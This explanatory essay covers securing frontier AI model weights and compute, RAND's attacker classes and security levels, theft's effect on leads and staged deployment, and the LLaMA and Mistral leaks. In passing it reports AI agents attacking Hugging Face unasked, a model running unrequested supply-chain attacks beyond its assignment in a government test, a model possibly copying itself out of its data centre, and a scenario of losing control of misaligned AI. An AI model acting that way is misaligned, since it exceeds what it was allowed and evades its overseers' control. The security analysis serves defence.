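# Securing frontier AI model weights and compute as a condition for AI transition plans

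## What does securing model weights and compute mean?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training, and they encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Compute means those specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Securing weights means keeping every copy inside systems that the developer controls. Securing compute means knowing who controls large collections of chips and what they run on them. Both matter beyond the companies' own security teams because most plans for a safe transition to very capable AI assume that a few known developers hold the strongest models and the compute behind them. Plans to use a lead over rivals, release models in steps, pause development or sign a treaty on AI development all depend on this assumption. It fails if someone steals a copy of the weights or runs a large project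 that nobody has noticed.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they pass enormous amounts of text, code and images through a network and adjust its weights slightly after each batch, until the network predicts the material well. In inference, they run the model with its weights fixed to produce outputs for customers or their own researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights shape those outputs by adjusting how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI laboratories, described the weights as "massive matrices" in the talk *Security*. Most weights are stored in data centres, though at the time of the talk some laboratories still had copies on researchers' laptops.

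### Why guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, gives the fullest argument for focusing protection on model weights. Everything that makes a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) expensive ends up in its weights. RAND collected estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took thousands of chip-years and cost $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. To reproduce such a model from scratch, a rival would need the compute, the training data and the methods.

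A thief needs much less. Among other things, a thief needs chips to run the model, and RAND put the price of running one in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write (four tokens make about three words). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than eleven trillion words of output. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024. Because that figure is for a fixed level of ability, a thief who takes the newest and largest model does not get the full reduction and still needs a large number of chips.

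The other requirement is the model's architecture, the layout of the network before training begins. RAND sees little hope of keeping it secret because an engineer could memorize it, many employees need to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Model weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind better models. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a watchful network team can notice a copy in transit. Most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs and read its outputs, so a company can let them do this through an interface without giving them the weights. Algorithmic insights are not bulky, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weight file gives its new owner a working capability at once, while a stolen method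 helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it.

A thief can also do more with a model than a customer can. Thiergart notes that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training, and the developer can't control how the model is used afterward. No one can recall the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

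Model weights are hard to guard because the company has to keep using them. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Commercial models have to be available online almost all the time, which limits how far anyone can isolate them.

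### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion): six national security officials who specialise in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They combined the interviews with published evidence on real attacks. They defined five classes of attacker and listed the "attack vectors", or routes by which someone could reach the weights. The experts then judged how feasible each route is for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker.

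The list has 38 vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

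The list includes a vector only if there was evidence of real-world use, most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Each category has its own defences. Hardware security keys resist the phishing that defeats passwords and many login codes. A company can guard against a bypass by keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, so that no forgotten copy sits on a weaker server. It can guard against bribery and extortion by giving fewer people access and requiring more than one of them to approve a sensitive operation. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, because an attacker needs only one open route.

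RAND groups attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which differ in staff, time, money and what the attacker already has in place. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
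| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
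| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The world's most capable states, for a handful of targets | SL5 |

OC4 attacks are routine for a major power. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can mount more than a hundred a year. Both state classes also draw on resources that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

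The levels are cumulative. A company gets much of the way to SL1 by using modern cloud platforms sensibly. SL2 means applying the industry's best practice everywhere. SL3 centres on reducing the number of ways in and the number of people with access to the weights. At SL4 the company stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and enforces its limits in specialised equipment. RAND judged SL5, which adds near-total isolation, impossible to achieve in 2024. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may hold dozens of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) and can use several on one target. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attackers in its class rather than one that can "likely"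 stop them.

All of this is structured expert judgement, and nobody has tested the levels against real attempts to steal weights. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are rounded central estimates of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about attacks by amateurs and criminals, but much less about attacks by states. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut access to the low tens of people. The scale is therefore least certain at its upper end, where plans about very capable AI would mostly need it. RAND expects any error there to understate the threat. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state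 attacks they knew of had never become public.

The levels have nonetheless become common shorthand. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that places both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, neither company could expect to stop a standard state operation. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that no company can handle the threats from states alone. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the firm's market. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 RAND study.

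### Outsiders, insiders and the home government

An insider is someone with legitimate access who copies the weights or helps another person to do so. RAND's report puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 has no planned defence against its own staff, though they are among its biggest risks at that stage. Thiergart wants laboratories to count AI systems as a new type of insider, since a capable model might try to copy itself out of the data centre where it works. RAND's five classes don't cover this case because they describe operations run by people.

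In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes a foreign government that wants to copy the weights in secret. Where a country's intelligence services have a record of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil, RAND expects companies to have a significantly harder time protecting the weights than the scale implies. A foreign service has to get past a data centre's guards, whereas a home government may command the police those guards would call. RAND's list of attack vectors includes armed break-in and military takeover, and a company's access rules are little use against either.

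### What theft is not

People often discuss theft of weights together with related problems that need other remedies, such as abuse through a normal account, where a customer asks a model for help with something harmful. In that case the developer still holds the weights and can monitor requests, filter answers and close the account. RAND's report excludes such abuse from its scope but counts distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as an attack vector. Distillation may also be done through an ordinary account.

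In a deliberate open release, the developer lets anyone download the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of choices, from fully private weights through limited access for some users to full public download, and warns that a public release is irreversible. Someone who downloads the weights can do what a thief can do with them, but a release gives everyone access openly and at the same time, while a theft may give access to a single government or gang without the developer's knowledge. RAND observes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value.

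Compute can be misused without stealing any weights. Someone with enough chips can secretly train a strong model of their own or run an existing one at great scale. Protecting a developer's weights does not prevent this, and RAND designed its security levels for weights, so they do not measure how well anyone oversees chips. Controlling compute can also limit the harm from stolen weights, because a thief can do little with them without inference compute.

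### The claim in its conditional form

RAND's report does not tell companies which security level to reach. According to its summary, the choice depends on what a model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. The summary also acknowledges a lively debate about whether some models need securing at all. The follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sets out what protection an organisation would need if it wanted to keep a given asset from an adversary of a given strength. By the same logic, an AI transition plan that needs a capability to stay in known hands also needs security that can withstand the strongest actor who wants that capability.

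The "known hands" condition applies to every holder. If three companies have models of roughly equal ability and only two reach SL4, a thief will target the third, so the plan is only as secure as that company.

The protection a model needs depends on whether attackers want it as well as on how capable they are. States reserve their billion-dollar operations for a handful of targets, and a model used only to draft marketing copy will not be among them. As models become more useful for weapons, intelligence or AI research, stronger attackers will want them, so protection that was adequate for one generation may fall short for the next even if no one has relaxed it.

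Attackers can also try again. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 64% for twenty attempts at 5% each. These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch. Still, a defence that stops most attempts may fail at some point during a transition plan.

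Security of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for a plan that depends on keeping a capability in known hands. A rival can develop an equivalent model independently, or another developer can publish one. According to *Beyond the Binary*, open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, and where that is true, securing the closed model's weights delays others by only those months. Some plans may not depend on keeping any capability in known hands. Planners whose plans do will need to choose a security level early, because RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take something like five years to develop and deploy. The level they need therefore depends on who will want the models that exist by then.

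## How does theft undo a plan that relies on a lead?

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. In some plans, a careful developer gains a lead, then slows down and puts its researchers and chips to work on making its models safe. Its rivals continue at full speed, and the plan succeeds if the developer finishes the safety work before they overtake it. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" and information security among four kinds of useful work. He acknowledged that many people who worried about AI risk expected careful AI projects to do more harm than good.

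How long a company can wait depends on its lead over the rivals who refuse to slow down. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of the nearest Chinese one can wait three months before it loses its lead. If the American companies agree to slow down together, the limit becomes the nine-month lead over China, which a theft from any one of them can erase.

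### How much time the plans need

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sorted plans by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The more seriously governments and companies take that danger, the more time they will set aside to deal with it.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from |
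|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement | About ten years | The agreement, which removes most of the race |
| B | The US government makes a longer lead a top national security priority | One to three years | The national lead, which the government helps to extend |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead, with little government help | Part of a lead of two to nine months | The company's own lead |
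| D | The leading company does not take the danger very seriously, though a small group of its staff does | Very little | Nobody sets a lead aside |

Theft does the most damage to Plans B and C, which depend on a lead. Plan C is more exposed because the company's lead is shorter and it must defend that lead against foreign intelligence services largely on its own. Theft does less damage under Plan D because the company was not going to use its lead for safety anyway.

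Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the most prominent recent case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI progress has sped up sharply since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei argues that today's models can teach researchers a lot about the dangers of later ones, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to provide much of this evidence.

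He also said that democracies acting by themselves can slow down by no more than the lead US companies have over authoritarian regimes, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

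Most estimates of the current lead are well short of a year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying "six to nine months". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average of seven months, measured by the research group Epoch AI, and adds two because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Even nine months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. To get that much time, the United States would need a longer lead or China's cooperation, and he asks for both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists stronger protection against model theft among his proposals, along with tighter controls on chip exports.

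Others doubt that a lead of this kind should determine how long to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". He wants a pause followed by an attempt at an international deal. If China won't agree, his fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, which again depends on the lead. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei implies and that fear of China is a weaker objection to slowing down.

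### What changes when a rival steals the model

A rival that steals the model's weights skips the months of training it would otherwise need to catch up. Once its engineers have the copy running, both sides have the same model, however large the lead was before.

After a theft, the leader loses much of its reason to wait. Waiting made sense while only a careful developer had the most capable model. Now the thief can run that model without the developer's safeguards and use it to build a stronger one. If the leader keeps holding back, it gives the thief time to get ahead. People in the company or government who never wanted to slow down also gain a strong argument against doing so.

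After a theft, any remaining lead comes from compute and from methods that have not leaked. A leader with far more chips can run more copies of the model and train a successor sooner. Its data and training techniques also help with the next model, and a thief can't simply recover them from the weights. But to extend its lead with these advantages, the leader has to train the successor it had planned to postpone.

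All of this assumes that the leader knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it will continue with a safety programme planned around a lead it no longer has.

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes one plausible course of events centered on such a theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that speeds up AI research, and pass them to the leading Chinese company, DeepCent. OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage to DeepCent. By the autumn OpenBrain has a far stronger model and evidence that this model may be misaligned. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using it while DeepCent is only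 about two months behind.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the committee presses on and humanity loses control of its AI systems. In the other, the committee slows down, and it can do so partly because the US government moves most of the trailing American companies' compute to OpenBrain. The second ending therefore depends on compute, the one part of the lead that the thieves could not copy.

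In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from the same group, the AI Futures Project, a theft also shrinks the lead. DeepCent trails by more than six months until China steals Agent-2. Both stories show how a theft early in the year can leave fewer options for a decision months later, but neither is evidence of how likely a theft is. They also don't corroborate each other, because they come from the same group.

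### The lead as an expected value

A simple formula shows how much a risk of theft takes out of the budget:

expected lead = L(1 − p) + pR

Suppose that a company would have a nine-month lead without a theft (L), the probability of a theft (p) is 50%, and a two-month lead would remain after a theft (R). The expected lead is 9 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 5.5 months, so on average the company would not have enough time for six months of planned safety work. The expected lead equals six months when p is about 43%, or 20% if L is seven months. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of p or R.

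The average of 5.5 months makes the company's position look better than it is. The company is equally likely to have nine months, enough to finish the work, or two, enough for a third of it. Doubling L to eighteen months raises the expected lead to ten, but a theft still leaves two. A larger lead may also raise p, since states put more effort into stealing a model that is further ahead of their own. The policy Qian heard in Washington, of getting further ahead first and slowing down later, therefore can't replace security.

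The formula also assumes the theft happens on the first day. If it happens in month five of a six-month safety effort, and the thief needs two more months to overtake, the company finishes in time. Security therefore has to hold for the length of the safety effort minus R, or four months in this example. For "an extra year or two", with the same R, it has to hold for ten to twenty-two months against an adversary who can keep trying.

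One modest measure could use up the two months of lead that remain after a theft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Lifland's group estimated the effect if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In its median result, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain.

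RAND's Sella Nevo says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that a national AI project would need SL5 only if keeping out top-priority state operations were critical. A plan to stay decisively ahead of China meets that condition.

### When a company's promise depends on its lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable, now includes a condition about the company's lead over competitors. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

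As in the budget, the reasoning is that if a company without a lead pauses, someone less careful takes over the frontier. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

If a company commits to pause only while it has a significant lead, a theft can end that commitment. A competitor that was nine months behind may have an equal model a day after stealing the weights. The company's own security failure would then loosen its duty to be careful. If the company doesn't notice the theft, it will overestimate its lead. It might then pause when it is no longer ahead, or tell the public that its safety effort has more time than it does.

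### What could soften the blow

The example's result depends heavily on its R of two months. Chinese companies are short of the chips they would need to exploit a stolen model. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times the compute of the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about thirteen months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If a shortage of chips held a thief back for even six months, a six-month safety effort could survive the theft.

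These estimates probably overstate R, though, because they describe how far apart two developers end up when each has to train its own models. A thief starts level with the leader and only has to go one step further while the leader stands still. The stolen model may also help with that step, because the models most worth stealing are the ones that speed up AI research. The thief's supply of chips matters here too, since it limits how many copies of the model can work on the problem.

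ChinaTalk also challenges the assumption that each month of slowdown uses up a month of lead. Chinese developers learn from American models, so when American laboratories release fewer of them, the Chinese slow down too. If the Americans hold new models back for six months, their Chinese rivals lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may barely change. That makes plans that rely on a lead more feasible than the month-for-month budget implies, but only while the withheld models stay inside the companies that made them, because a thief can take a model before it is released.

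Finally, a theft that the victim notices may provoke a response, such as sanctions, sabotage or tighter export controls. The prospect could deter a thief, and an effective response would increase R. But in the closest precedent, the Trump administration has held back from sanctions on Chinese companies found to have systematically trained their models on the outputs of American ones, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Washington might react more strongly to the theft of weights for a model with military uses, which is more serious than copying outputs. It might also tell its own companies to speed up, which would end the safety effort that the lead was meant to make time for.

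## What happens to gradual deployment once weights leak?

A developer without much of a lead can still lower the risk by deploying a model gradually. It starts with a small group of users, watches what they do, fixes what goes wrong, and then admits more people or lifts some restrictions. This works because the developer runs every copy of the model. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy without most of the controls that gradual deployment depends on.

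| Control | How the developer uses it | What a thief's copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and adds separate filters, called classifiers, that block what gets through | The classifiers stay behind, and the thief can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | Scans requests and answers for signs of misuse | The thief's requests never reach the developer |
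| Account bans | Closes the accounts of people who misuse the model | The thief has no account to close |
| Tiered access | Gives vetted customers abilities that the public doesn't get | The thief has every ability |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off for some or all customers | The copy keeps running |

Of a model's safeguards, only the trained refusals are stored in the weights, and a thief might not even have to remove them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at hacking for general release, says that some of its risk tests use a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Anyone who stole that version could use it at once.

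Withdrawal is the bluntest of these controls, and Anthropic used it in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the two models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for every customer. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The company thought the order was an overreaction, since the jailbreak had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known. The order could take effect because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

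The same statement acknowledges that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so a leak removes protection that was already incomplete. Still, a developer that hosts the model can find a jailbreak in its logs and update the safeguards, which it cannot do for a stolen copy.

### The LLaMA leak

RAND's two examples of irreversible leaks both began with a developer sending weights to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models. It gave the weights to researchers, approving applications one by one, under a licence that barred commercial use. The models matched or beat much larger ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on benchmarks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

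On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. The files spread as torrents, which have no central server to shut down because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. One user asked Meta to add a torrent link to the company's GitHub page.

Meta could do little about the leak. GitHub took down one user's copy after Meta complained of copyright infringement, according to VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and the head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its release strategy. It also said it would keep sharing its research openly, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

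After LLaMA leaked, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Three months later, the two senators who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak, but they could point to only minor misuse. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. Stanford had also taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, because it gave wrong and troubling answers, but Meta had offered LLaMA to academics regardless of the leak. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting LLaMA, but they cited no cases of this.

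The thin record of harm from the LLaMA leak is weak evidence that little harm occurred. Text from a private copy carries no label, and nobody was logging the requests, so a scam written with it would look like any other scam. Once its weights leak, a developer no longer has its best means of finding out how people use the model.

### The Mistral leak

One of Mistral's models leaked through a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a set of files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. Testers noticed the model's quality before they knew who had made it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, and that on one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

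Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak. He said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. The copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark of its origin, and quantised, meaning Mistral had stored its weights as less precise numbers so the model would run on weaker computers.

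Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files. A takedown would have achieved little by then. In the public Hugging Face discussion under the files, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user said that people had already converted the model back to a higher-precision format several times, and another ran it on a rented server for $30 a month. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported no misuse, but both were writing within days of the leak.

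Meta and Mistral had both shared weights with other organisations under agreements not to pass them on, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone broke into either company. Meta used a kind of tiered access, with approved researchers in the top tier, but because those researchers received the files themselves, one breach of the terms ended the restrictions for everyone.

### What a leak would release in 2026

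Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in much tighter stages. Before letting most of its own staff use an early version on 24 February 2026, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April, Anthropic therefore launched Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software access to the model for cybersecurity work only.

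Anthropic was cautious because Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than its previous model, Opus 4.6, which had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes these results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the restriction was justified, because maintainers of widely used software were already reporting a surge of good AI-written bug reports.

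By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. Vetted users got Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

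The restricted phase had lasted nine weeks. A leak of Mythos Preview in April would have released its full hacking ability without terms of use, filters or logs, which Anthropic never planned to offer anyone. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools to defend themselves, but it had reached about 50. Finding flaws had become faster than fixing them. Maintainers had to check each report, write a fix and get it to users, and attackers with the same model could have exploited the flaws in the meantime.

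OpenAI made similar arrangements for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, the company classified the model as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on OpenAI's scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

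A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives some idea of what those limits hold back. The institute ran a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, reaching targets outside its assignment through software they depended on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A thief would also be running the model without classifiers, and it might attack systems the thief never chose. Because the attacks were simulated, the figures can't show how often a stolen copy would succeed against defended networks.

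People outside Project Glasswing have reportedly already used Mythos Preview. Members of a private Discord group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials, and details from a data breach at the recruitment start-up Mercor helped the group guess the model's online location. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

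Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* that the company had no evidence the access went beyond a contractor's systems. Neither outlet mentions copied weights. If the reports are right, the model still ran on a service Anthropic controlled, so the company could lock the intruders out by cancelling the credentials. Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA this way once the torrent was circulating.

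### Is a leak really irreversible?

A developer can't regain control of leaked weights, because nobody can show that the last copy is gone. However, the advantage of having the weights is usually temporary. In July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. From then on, the leaked files gave their holders little that they couldn't get legally.

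In 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, and by four to seven months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the main effect of a public leak is to make such a model available without safeguards up to a year earlier.

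But a few months can be longer than the whole staged release. Four months is almost twice the nine weeks that Project Glasswing's partners had before Anthropic released a public model of the same class. The measured lag may also understate the head start from a withheld model, since rivals can't learn from it in the way ChinaTalk described. And the lag depends on companies continuing to publish weights, which they may stop doing if their models become dangerous enough.

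How defenders can use the extra months depends on the capability. If it is hacking, they can repair software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the maintainers fixed it. A stolen copy of the model can't use that flaw against updated machines. Most of the harm from a leaked hacking model therefore happens before people install the fixes, though the fixes don't undo earlier thefts.

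Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because no update can protect everyone from a new pathogen within weeks. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. That judgement relied on the model's safeguards, so it doesn't apply to a copy without them. For novel weapons, Anthropic expected the risk to stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Neither measure of the open-weight lag is specific to biology, so it's unclear how soon other models would offer the same help.

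Encryption is the hardest case. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that leading AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger standards immediately. Nobody has published what the companies found. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the findings were separate from a theoretical result Anthropic had published that week (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, republished by Hindustan Times). The NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption.

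CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that if the weaknesses are serious, the companies hold a secret that someone could steal. The thief might not need the model, because a mathematical method could fit in a short document. A thief who took the weights and had enough chips might get the model to find the method again.

Spy agencies already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Switching to stronger encryption protects later messages, but not the recordings an adversary already has. Once the adversary learns how to decrypt those recordings, their contents are permanently exposed.

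Even here, a leak may change only when the recorded messages become readable. If another laboratory would find and publish the same weakness four months later, the leak would expose them four months early. That can matter a great deal for a military plan but hardly at all for a list of informants, whose names stay sensitive for decades. The greater harm is that the leak would come before governments and companies finish upgrading, so an adversary could read new messages as well as old ones.

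All of these estimates assume that the leak is public. If a government steals the weights and keeps quiet about it, defenders don't know that they need to hurry, and the developer keeps admitting users in stages while an adversary runs the model without limits. After a public leak, restricting the hosted version would mainly hold back people who follow the rules, so the developer might do better to open the model to every defender it can reach, well before the safeguards are ready.

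## Why does a pause or treaty need secure weights?

An agreement between governments could give safety researchers far more time than any company's lead. If the United States and China slow down together, neither has to stay ahead of the other, and safety work can continue for as long as the agreement lasts. Both will want evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they can't count the copies of a model's weights, so an agreement that limits new models depends on how well each side guards the models it already has.

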